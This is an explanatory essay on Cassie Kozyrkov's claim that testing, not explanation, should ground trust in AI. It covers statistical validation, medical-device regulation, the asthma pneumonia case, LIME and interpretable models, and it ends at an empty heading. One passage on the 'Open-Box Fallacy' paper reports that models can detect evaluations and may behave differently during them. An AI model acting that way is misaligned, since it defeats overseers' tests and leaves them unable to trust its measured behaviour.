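# Cassie Kozyrkov's "Explainable AI won't deliver" and the dispute over testing and explanation

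## What Kozyrkov's essay argues

Explainable AI, or XAI, refers to methods and research meant to make an AI system's outputs understandable to people. Many of its supporters hope that people who can see how a system reached an answer will know whether to trust it. In the 2018 essay "Explainable AI won't deliver. Here's why," the statistician Cassie Kozyrkov argued that an explanation is a poor basis for trusting an AI system and that careful testing is a better one. The essay appeared on the technology site HackerNoon and the blogging platform Medium.

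Kozyrkov was then chief decision scientist at Google. *Google's 'chief decision scientist' explains why she left the company* (Jones, 2023) reports that she took the role in 2018 and left in 2023, after ten years at the company. She has a master's degree in mathematical statistics and began but did not finish a doctorate in psychology and neuroscience. The essay draws on both subjects, relying on statistical testing and a comparison with human brains. She now runs an AI consultancy, Kozyr.

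### The concepts behind the argument

Ordinary software consists of instructions that a programmer writes to get from an input to the right output. Anyone who can read the code can in principle follow what the program does. Machine learning, the kind of AI the essay discusses, uses examples instead. To make a program that recognises cats, people label many pictures "cat" or "not cat" and let an algorithm search for a pattern that separates them. Kozyrkov called this "thing labelling with examples rather than instructions" in a London talk covered in HR Magazine's *Cassie Kozyrkov*.

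That search is called training, and it produces a model, which is in effect a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The algorithm sets the parameters so that the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A neural network can have millions or billions of parameters. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* points out that developers choose the model's design and what it learns from, but typically do not set particular parameters or determine how the model reaches an answer.

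A model can also do well on its training examples by more or less memorising them, which doesn't help it with new pictures. Developers therefore keep some examples, called held-out test data, out of training and use them only to measure how well the finished model performs. Kozyrkov usually compares this to an exam. A student who has already seen the questions may pass on memory alone, and computers memorise very well, so the test has to use material that is new to the system and relevant to the task. She gave that account at a conference in June 2019, which VentureBeat covered in *Google's chief decision scientist*.

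A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot follow. A post hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output, produced afterwards by a separate method. For images, it is often a heat map showing which regions most influenced the result. Because the account comes from outside the model, it may not match what the model did. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough that people can read how it reaches its output, such as a short decision tree or a list of rules. The distinction matters because Kozyrkov's argument applies much more to post hoc explanations of complicated models than to models that are simple to begin with.

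### The argument, step by step

According to the essay's summary on HackerNoon, people drawn to XAI by the conversation about trust will find that "it can't deliver the protection you're hoping for" and is instead a source of "incomplete inspiration". The fullest account of the reasoning comes from a critic, Henner Hinze, who writes on the design of AI products and published the account in Wolters Kluwer's *Peeking Into the Black Box* in 2021. Hinze accepts some of the premises but rejects the conclusion.

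Kozyrkov starts with why people use machine learning at all. If someone could write down the steps for a task, ordinary software would be enough, and its code would also serve as its explanation. People use examples instead when they can't write down the steps, as with recognising a cat from the brightness of several million pixels. In Hinze's retelling, complex algorithms exist because some problems are too complex for simple methods. Kozyrkov still makes this point. JetBrains' *5 Takeaways from Our Conversation With Cassie Kozyrkov* (2026) quotes her as wanting executives to hear "complexity adoption" whenever they say "AI adoption", since "there is no other way to solve what we need to solve."

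Successful training moves that complexity into the model. A printout of every parameter and multiplication behind a single output would be complete and faithful, but no reader could use it. People cannot picture a thousand dimensions, and they are bad at understanding relationships in which the effect of one input depends on the values of many others. The problems people give to AI typically involve both, so an explanation that a person can understand has to simplify. The omitted details may be the ones that matter for trust, because someone who reads a two-line reason for one output cannot tell whether what was left out will cause a mistake on the next.

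In 2025 Kozyrkov gave a similar warning to the journalist Jon Fortt, in *How AI can make us better decision-makers, with Cassie Kozyrkov*. Fortt had suggested that a chatbot asked about the best possible life might look at who has the most followers on Instagram, then list what those people have in common. She replied that any process simple enough to discuss like this is a shortcut, and that what actually happens in such systems is "just too big for us to hold in there".

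Kozyrkov then observes that we trust other people even though nobody can inspect the workings of every neuron in their brains. Trust therefore cannot generally require an account of the mechanism. (Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI* independently takes human interaction as a possible template for questioning AI.) Hinze replies that people can at least give reasons for what they do.

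Kozyrkov's remarks to Fortt contain an answer to that reply, though she was talking about human decisions in general and not defending the essay. She said that experimenters can plant a choice in a participant's mind and then ask why the participant picked red over blue. The participant will confidently explain that red was a grandmother's favourite colour. Stage magicians rely on the same effect. If she is right, many of the reasons people give are themselves post hoc explanations, made up by someone who does not know the real cause. This weakens the argument that machines should give reasons because people do, but it does not show that human reasons are usually false or that hearing them is useless.

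Kozyrkov argues that people should rely on testing. She told the London audience that to find out whether a student has learned calculus, you set exam questions rather than take the student's word for it or go into the brain with a scalpel. She uses the example to favor test performance over both self-report and direct inspection.

In the best-known part of the argument, Kozyrkov asks which of two spaceships you would board. Spaceship 1 has precise equations for how it operates but has never flown. Nobody knows how Spaceship 2 flies, but it has undergone extensive testing and years of successful flights. Kozyrkov prefers the tested ship, according to Hinze's Wolters Kluwer article. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?* (Malizia and Paternò, 2023) reports that Kozyrkov also put the choice to the audience at World Summit AI in 2018. Malizia and Paternò decline to pick, calling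 the question philosophical.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

Some of these steps support the conclusion better than others. Hinze accepts that explanations people can grasp leave things out, and this is hard to dispute, at least for large models. But it only makes explanations imperfect evidence, and tests are imperfect evidence too because they cover only some cases. The comparison with brains shows that people can do without an account of the mechanism, but not that having one would add nothing.

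Kozyrkov's conclusion that testing is the better basis for trust depends on a further premise, that performance on well-chosen new cases is a better guide to how a system will behave than any explanation simple enough to understand. She uses the spaceship example to support this premise, and most people probably share her preference for the tested ship. But the ships differ in two ways, since one has a flight record and the other comes with the equations. The example therefore shows that testing beats explanation when a traveller can have only one of them. If both ships had identical flight records and one also came with the equations, most travellers would presumably choose that one.

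The flight record is also unusually good evidence, because in Malizia and Paternò's version the years of successful flights include the same trip the passenger is about to take. A new AI system on its first day of use has only results from tests that may or may not resemble the cases it will handle. So the comparison supports trust in a system with a long record under the same conditions, and the support weakens the further a real system is from that.

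Kozyrkov's argument is also limited by its premise, which covers only tasks that nobody can reduce to instructions. If a short list of rules does a job as well as a neural network, a reader can understand a faithful account of the model in full, and the claim that simplification is unavoidable fails for that job. Defenders of interpretable models dispute how many of the tasks people now give to black boxes can't be reduced to instructions, which is an empirical question.

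Kozyrkov's dismissive phrase "incomplete inspiration" still leaves explanation a use, because an explanation can give a developer an idea. If a heat map lights up the corner of every photograph, the developer may suspect that the model relies on something there, and can test this by cropping the photographs and measuring what happens. This fits a division of labour that Kozyrkov described in a 2018 interview with the machine-learning conference MLconf, in which analysts help a team find a promising solution quickly, machine learning produces a working one, and you need statistics "to be sure your working solution actually works".

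### Her wider views on testing

In the same interview, she told MLconf that the world represented in the training data is the only one in which a developer can expect success, so a good test score is weaker evidence of how a system will perform somewhere new. She also described a Google project to remove duplicate business listings from Google Maps, which shows that someone has to decide what counts as success before a test can measure it. The problem is obvious when a search for coffee returns the same café twenty times under slightly different names. But a listing could have any number of duplicates, and it was hard to define a score for how well the system removed them, or a way of sampling listings to estimate that score.

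Much of her later advice is about that decision. In the talk HR Magazine covered, which she gave while still at Google, her rule was "Trust nothing, test everything". She wanted companies to employ skilled decision-makers who would settle in advance how good is good enough and how to measure it. The standard depends on the task and need not be "better than human". She wanted a diverse group of people to write and mark the test, since one narrow group may miss the same problems there that it missed in the data. She repeated the advice to set the standard first in Microsoft's *Cassie Kozyrkov on how AI can be a leadership partner* (2025), joking that people should set the goalposts before kicking the ball, because afterwards anyone can place them around wherever it went.

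Generative AI, which produces text or images instead of labels, makes the standard much harder to set. On a late-2025 podcast, Info-Tech Research Group's *Why AI Is Failing*, Kozyrkov contrasted it with older machine learning, in which there was one right answer and the developer could count errors, such as labeling a picture of a cat "dog" or forecasting 72 degrees for a day that turns out to be 75. A request for a polite email has endless right and wrong answers, and no formula separates the acceptable ones from the rest. A company can instead measure something countable, such as the staff time the emails save. But then it has to know whether staff used the tool at all, and the average saving is a poor guide to the risk that a rare email becomes a public relations disaster.

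She and Fortt discussed one partial remedy. A developer can put the same question to a model a hundred times and show the user how often each answer comes back. If 99 of the 100 answers to "what is two plus two?" contain a four, the system can display high confidence. This measures consistency, which she made clear is not the same as accuracy. A model that has learned a common mistake will repeatedly name Sydney as the capital of Australia. The method also uses about a hundred times as much computing, which is one reason companies rarely offer it.

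Since tests will miss things, she pairs them with safety nets that limit the damage when the system fails. She was already giving this advice in 2019, when she said that a student with top marks can be more dangerous than a mediocre one because nobody has prepared for the top student's mistakes. VentureBeat gave the example of a homeowner whose smart camera mistook the Batman on his T-shirt for a stranger's face and locked him out; the PIN on the lock was the safety net. By late 2025 she was telling Info-Tech Research Group that companies automating with generative AI should put guardrails around it and expect the guardrails to be wrong too. She thinks the risk is much lower when one person reads each output before acting on it, and she warned executives that the ease of using AI this way doesn't mean automation at scale will be easy.

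Kozyrkov went furthest in her most recent statement, a JetBrains interview published in February 2026, where she said "Don't trust. Don't even trust the test" and "wrap everything in safety nets". JetBrains interprets this to mean that testing can be too incomplete or can reveal a problem too late, especially with agents, AI systems that take actions on their own. Her emphasis has changed since 2019, when she said of a model facing new and relevant cases that "if it works then, then it works", but this is hardly a reversal, because she also mentioned safety nets in that talk. The safeguards that JetBrains lists are monitoring, fallback logic, human review and clear limits on what the AI may do, so she hasn't moved towards explanation. Human review is the hardest of these to reconcile with the 2018 essay, because a reviewer who has to approve or stop a single action needs more information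 than the system's average score.

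## Why testing may be a better basis for trust than explanation

A good test gives people an estimate of how often a system fails and a measure of how far off that estimate might be. Explanations rarely come with either, which is probably the best reason to agree with Kozyrkov that testing is the better basis for trust. But if the test is poor, the estimate can be misleading.

### How to run the test

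Suppose a bank wants to use a model that reads the amounts on handwritten cheques. Kozyrkov advises setting the standard first, so the bank decides what counts as a failure, such as any wrong amount, and how many failures it will accept. In *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo describes a much less careful case, a Duke University model for choosing breast cancer patients' chemotherapy. Its developers left out data points that didn't fit, and the university began using it on patients before anyone had validated it.

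The bank then needs representative test data, drawn in the same way as the cases the system will handle in use. A random sample of last month's cheques would do, including smudged ones. Where the cases come from can matter more than the score. Mayo compares a machine that succeeds in 90% of operations with a doctor who succeeds in 80%, and points out that the doctor may be getting the most difficult patients.

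The bank keeps its sample away from the developers, runs the test once and reports the result with its uncertainty.

### The rule of three

Suppose the model reads 3,000 cheques without an error. The bank can then work out how high the model's error rate could plausibly be, though it can't conclude that the model never makes errors.

Let p be the chance that the model misreads any one cheque. If the cheques are independent, the chance that it reads n of them without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, a flawless run is very unlikely. The bank looks for the value of p at which a flawless run would happen only 5% of the time:

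(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3, and therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 cheques it gives 0.001, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the model misreads fewer than about 0.1% of cheques. The 95% means that a bank that always calculates its upper limit this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time. The chance that this particular model is that good also depends on what the bank had reason to believe before the test, so it may not be 95%.

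A single error raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Confirming a very low failure rate also requires a very large test. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases takes about three million cases without a failure.

The same arithmetic shows why the bank should test only once. A model that misreads one cheque in 1,000 still has about a 5% chance of reading 3,000 without an error. If the developers tested 20 such models, each on its own fresh sample, there would be a 64% chance that at least one made no errors, so an error-free result would be very weak evidence of the model's accuracy. Reusing one sample adds another problem, because the developers learn from each attempt which changes suit those particular cheques.

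The rule also rests on several assumptions:

- The cases are independent. If the 3,000 cheques came from 300 customers, and the model either could or couldn't read a given customer's handwriting, the bank would really have 300 cases and a limit of 1%.
- The cheques in the test resemble the ones the model will read later.
- The bank notices every failure. If its clerks catch only half of the misreadings, finding none is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2%.
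- Nobody changes the model after the test.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the limit applies to the average error rate across all cheques, and the rate for a small group of customers could be much higher. But the bank can check most of the assumptions without knowing how the model works. It can count customers, have a second clerk recheck the amounts and compare this month's cheques with last month's. Someone who reads the model's reasons for ten cheques and finds them sensible has no comparable way to work out how often the model will be wrong.

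### The comparison with drugs

Medicine has long relied on evidence from testing. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (*Science*, 2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should not strictly require explanations for medical AI. They were writing about post hoc explanations, which typically come from a simpler algorithm that imitates the black box imperfectly. A doctor who studies the imitation may feel that they understand the device itself, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels in a scan may also produce a very different explanation.

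They would rather the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, put more emphasis on well-designed clinical trials, at least for some higher-risk devices. Such a trial measures how a device performs when its intended users operate it. This covers more than the cheque test does, since a doctor may ignore a correct output or follow a wrong one.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar view the same year in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They called for rigorous validation of medical AI inside and outside the institution that developed it, and cautioned against requiring explainability. In a passage that Mayo quotes, they compared AI to the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol). Researchers have competing accounts of how it works, but many randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective.

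Babic and colleagues note that many doctors don't know the design or results of the trials behind a drug they prescribe. They trust the drug because the FDA approved it and other experts scrutinise and use it. Their trust is reasonable as long as the regulator demanded good evidence.

 

Babic and colleagues point out that the FDA had cleared most AI devices through a route called 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. So the comparison with drugs is a better argument for changing what regulators ask for than for trusting the devices now on sale.

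Babic and colleagues also allow exceptions. Researchers can use post hoc explanations to generate hypotheses and then test them, much as Kozyrkov allows explanation as inspiration. They would also want an interpretable model, even if it were somewhat less accurate, for deciding which kidney patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, because fairness requires clear reasons set in advance.

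### What running a system can settle

Shen (2022) argues more generally in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Shen treats an AI system as a tool, so trusting it means expecting it to do a particular job. People first have to specify the job, including the cases it covers and what counts as success. If they can then run the system on any cases they like, they can measure how well it does the job without looking inside. Doctors already trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

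Shen argues that interpretability isn't sufficient, using ordinary software as an example. An engineer may trust a very short program after reading it, but good practice requires also running tests on a long one. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a piece of code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

The claim that running a system is enough to establish trust in it follows largely from how Shen defines trust, and Shen concedes that such testing can take enormous effort in practice. Testing also requires access that a patient or loan applicant rarely has. Shen accepts that looking inside a system can help people predict its behaviour from less data when the task is hard to specify or suitable test cases are scarce. The argument is therefore strongest for a well-defined task with plenty of test cases, like reading cheques.

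Several recent papers turn this position into proposals for regulation. In *Beyond Explainability*, the legal scholars Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) propose making validation before and after release a central requirement, with independent auditors and legal liability for failures. They would still require developers to invest in explainability where the cost is reasonable and the benefits are significant. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), a position paper whose nearly 50 authors include Ghassemi, proposes that qualified experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. It criticizes post hoc explanation but supports interpretable models and technical study of how models work.

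*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. It extends Kozyrkov's comparison with human minds to the institutions that oversee people's work. Hospitals and regulators rely on exams and supervised practice before they let a surgeon operate, and on monitoring and the power to withdraw a licence afterwards. The paper proposes similar arrangements for AI. Regulators would authorise particular uses of a model instead of the model as a whole, because a model's ability can vary sharply between similar tasks. In one field experiment the paper cites, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on a task beyond the AI's ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution.

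Under their scheme, each use would need a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring, someone accountable, a way for affected people to object and a procedure for withdrawing permission. A use that lacked any one of these would not go ahead, however well it did on the others. Konrad and colleagues explain that a test score alone is not enough, because models can often detect an evaluation and could behave differently during one. In one study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling evaluations from real use, against 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Konrad and colleagues also accept that studying a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims.

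### The evidence on explanations

If explanations are a good basis for trust, researchers should be able to show that explanations help people trust the right systems, but much of the existing research doesn't measure whether they do.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and users' trust, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation in trust. The results differed considerably between studies, and about 78% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average may not describe any particular setting well.

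Sixty of the studies measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, and the others used methods such as interviews and observation. They therefore provide a lot of evidence about how much people reported trusting a system, but little about warranted trust, which is trust justified by the system's actual reliability. An ideal explanation would raise trust in reliable systems and lower it in unreliable ones, so studies covering both kinds might find no correlation between explanation and trust. The size of the correlation therefore can't prove whether explanations work, but the low figure does undercut the claim that explaining a system will make people trust it much more.

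Researchers also seldom test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on XAI and searched their titles and abstracts for terms such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment". They read the 253 papers that remained, and 128 of these, or 0.7% of the original total, had tested an explanation on people.

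The true share is almost certainly higher. Suh and colleagues didn't read the other 18,001 papers, and they didn't search for "user study", a common name for this kind of research. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five evaluated explanations with users. Even one in five is low for a field meant to make AI understandable to people, and some of the tests were weak. Some papers used only two or three experts, and in many, the researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the system explainable.

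Explanation methods can also disagree about the same output. Suppose a model sounds an alarm if either of two readings is high, and a patient has both. A method that removes one reading at a time will give neither any credit for the alarm, since the alarm stays on. A method that averages over every order of removing them will give each reading half the credit. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and a doctor who sees only one may not realise this.

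### When the testing is thin

One objection is that careful testing is rare in practice. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite a review by Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, in which only 62 of 692 documents for FDA-approved AI devices (9.0%) contained a prospective post-market study. Such a study follows a device's performance after it goes on sale. Almost 63% of the documents didn't give the number of people in the test.

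Later counts are no more encouraging. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices and found randomised trials for six. Among devices whose summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300. By the rule of three, a device that makes no errors on 300 independent cases could still have a failure rate of 1%. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 of 1,357 devices to registered trials, and three of those devices had trials that measured outcomes such as death or serious illness.

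These reviews cover public records, so they may miss some testing. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links in FDA documents, and they note that the agency also has monitoring that the public can't see. But a doctor can't base trust on unpublished results. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes the team's proposed remedy, which includes studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and at least 2,000 afterwards. With no failures, studies of 500 and 2,000 patients would put upper limits of 0.6% and 0.15% on the failure rate.

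Some evidence suggests that AI-enabled medical devices with clinical studies are recalled less often. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without one. The gap shrinks once they account for other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimate a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

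An explanation can't show how often a device fails, so it isn't a better basis for trust even when testing has been limited. But limited testing does restrict what Kozyrkov's argument can justify today. If a device has little published evidence, her standard gives a doctor reason to withhold trust until someone does the testing.

### Testing the explanations

Explanations could meet the same standard if researchers tested them properly. Mayo quotes David Watson, an XAI researcher who complains that XAI methods don't quantify their expected error rates. Watson says this makes it impossible to put explanations to "severe tests". In Mayo's work, a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. If a method couldn't have detected bias in a model, its failure to find any isn't evidence that the model is fair.

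Mayo doesn't take a side between explanation and testing, and she wants critics to probe black boxes just as hard. She cites the econometrician Aris Spanos, who argues that this style of modelling assumes, without testing, that the data are independent and come from one unchanging source. The rule of three depends on the same assumption. Mayo suggests developing explanation methods that help people find faults in a model and challenge its decisions, instead of methods that merely imitate the model.

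Researchers could test such a method severely by planting faults. They could train 300 image models to rely on a small mark in the corner of each picture, confirm that removing the mark changes the models' answers, and count how often the method identifies the mark. If it did so every time, they could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 1% of faults of that kind, provided the 300 models were independent and resembled the ones people wanted to check.

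## What interpretability advocates say testing misses

Few people answered Kozyrkov's essay by name. The most direct reply is Hinze's article for Wolters Kluwer. Hinze takes the spaceship with years of safe flights and asks why anyone should have boarded it before it had a record, and how its passengers would know when it had become too old to fly safely.

Hinze points out that testing a new AI system in real use may be too dangerous, and that lab results may not carry over. Developers can partly address this by running the system silently. For example, a hospital could record a model's warnings for six months without showing them to any doctor, then compare them with what happened to the patients.

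The question about the ageing ship is harder to answer. The world changes after a test, so a system that worked well can get worse without anyone noticing. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and the cases it handles in use. Hinze thinks spotting the decline takes insight into how the machine operates. People can also detect it through monitoring, but only after the failures have begun and if someone can see them. For example, a bank that turns down a loan applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid.

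Malizia and Paternò, who left the spaceship choice open, ask for "Understandable AI" rather than explanation, which would serve people who aren't technical specialists. A developer may want a dashboard of hypothetical cases, while a borrower may only need to know that a late payment lowered their credit score. They concede that it is hard to find real applications that XAI has improved. They argue well for designing explanations around the people who use them, but they don't show that explanations catch faults that tests miss. The best evidence for that comes from two studies older than Kozyrkov's essay.

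### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a research project set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, described what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

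The researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and decided not to use them on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else might need fixing.

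A hypothetical example shows why an ordinary test would not have helped. Suppose a hospital sets aside the records of 10,000 admitted pneumonia patients for testing. Of the 1,000 with asthma, who all went to intensive care, 50 died (5%). Of the other 9,000, 990 died (11%). A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 11% for everyone else matches both death rates exactly.

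The hospital then treats anyone with a predicted risk below 6% at home, which includes every patient with asthma. If 25% of the patients with asthma die at home, 250 of the next 1,000 will die instead of 50, even though the model whose predictions sent them home passed its test.

A larger set of records would only confirm the 5% more precisely. A silent run would not reveal the problem either, because doctors would still send patients with asthma to intensive care. Worse, a corrected model that predicted 25% for these patients would score lower on the records than the dangerous one, so a developer who chose by test score would pick the wrong model.

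### Testing the policy

A good reply on Kozyrkov's behalf is that the hospital tested the wrong thing. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, explain the pneumonia case in much the same way. The researchers who built the model trained it to estimate how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care. They wanted to know the patient's chances at home, and they openly assumed that the two would be similar for low-risk patients. Hospital records are not representative of patients treated at home, so a tester who followed Kozyrkov's advice shouldn't have accepted them.

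The hospital could instead test the policy by sending home a random half of the patients the model rates as low-risk and comparing deaths between the two halves. With the invented numbers, this would expose the fault quickly. If 40 patients with asthma went home, about ten would die, while the model predicts two. But the test would cause about eight extra deaths to reveal a fault that a doctor could have seen by reading one rule. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data.

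Reading the model avoids this problem only if the reader recognises the bad rule. Caruana and colleagues tried to make that easier with a model that scores each feature of a patient, adds up the scores and converts the total into a probability. Each feature's score has its own graph, as do ten pairs of features. On 4,352 held-out patients the model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of random forests, a black-box method that combines many decision trees.

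The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain apparently lowered the risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, says the researchers believe the old neural network had learned about chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody knew at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about them.

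Other patterns were harder to judge. The risk jumped at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement or a change of insurance might explain the first jump, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they can't rule out a quirk of the model. People can find patterns to investigate by reading a model, but they still need other evidence to tell which are faults.

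They also need other evidence for the repair. Caruana and colleagues would remove the asthma score or have experts redraw it. But hospital patients' records can't show how many would have died at home, so the experts would have to estimate that number. Lasko and colleagues criticise this kind of patch because the model still predicts the wrong thing. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) comes close to agreeing when he calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but unsuitable for treatment decisions.

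### Huskies, wolves and snow

The other study concerns shortcuts, patterns that predict well in the available data but have no dependable link to what the system is supposed to judge. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a widely known method of post hoc explanation. It explains one output at a time and needs no access to the inside of the model. For a picture, it works like this:

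1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
5. Fit a simple model that predicts the black box's output from which patches are visible.
6. Show the user the patches that matter most in the simple model.

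In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the black box's output for an altered copy z, and g(z′) is the simple model's prediction from the list of visible patches. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that are more like the original. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, in practice by limiting how many patches the explanation can use. The explanation describes the black box only near this one picture, and it can miss patterns that don't belong to any patch. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", greying out parts of one won't show why.

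Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice when a model relies on a shortcut. They trained a model to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, deliberately chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The model called an animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. The researchers introduced the flaw themselves, but Hinze retells the study as a discovery about an accurate model.

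They showed ten of the model's outputs to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the model misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

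This is decent evidence that an explanation can help people identify a fault, but weaker evidence that explanations produce warranted trust. Every student saw a bad model, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have raised trust in a good one or simply made people suspicious. It also had no comparison group that saw the pictures twice without explanations. A tester who thought of snow could have found the problem without LIME, because the model misclassified both pictures that broke the pattern, but the explanation helped by showing people what to test.

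A less famous experiment in the same paper is more worrying for anyone who relies on held-out data, because nobody planted the flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to classify posts from online discussion groups as being about Christianity or atheism. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words from the headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

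The researchers then collected 819 web pages on each subject. The model scored 57.3% on these, when guessing would give about 50%. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the held-out posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%. The held-out test had therefore ranked the worse model higher. People recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, were good at choosing the better model after seeing explanations of a few posts. But the researchers still needed another test, on data from a different source, to establish how badly the first model did.

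Lasko and colleagues report the same problem in hospitals, where a medical model often performs much worse at a second hospital. Adding data from the second hospital to the training can fix this, but the model's performance at a third may still be close to random. A model can pick up on which X-ray machine took an image, for example, or that someone ordered a laboratory test at the weekend.

They don't think such patterns are always a mistake. A radiologist also wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and this information can improve a diagnosis. The pattern becomes a problem when it doesn't hold at the next hospital. Reading the model also wouldn't reveal every cause of poor performance. A widely sold model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did worse in an outside evaluation partly because the evaluators had defined sepsis more carefully. A local test revealed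 this, which no explanation of the model could have done.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, agrees with Kozyrkov about post hoc explanations but draws a different conclusion. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that such explanations can't be completely faithful. A completely faithful explanation would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one output in ten, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also shows a picture of a dog for which the heat map explaining "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one explaining "transverse flute".

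Rudin would replace the black box with an interpretable model wherever one performs equally well. One of the examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is

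- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

The shorter model is also easier to use correctly. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin disputes the widespread belief that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved performance much more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and training again. Malizia and Paternò accept that interpretable models can match black boxes on data in tables, but note that neural networks perform remarkably well on images and language.

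Rudin proposes that policymakers bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would require developers to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. Both proposals depend on testing, because only testing can show that two models perform equally well, and, as Mayo points out, a readable model still needs validation. But when the scores are equal, the asthma rule is a good reason to prefer the model that a doctor can read. The disagreement is about tasks for which nobody has yet built an equally good interpretable model.

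### Explanations that find faults

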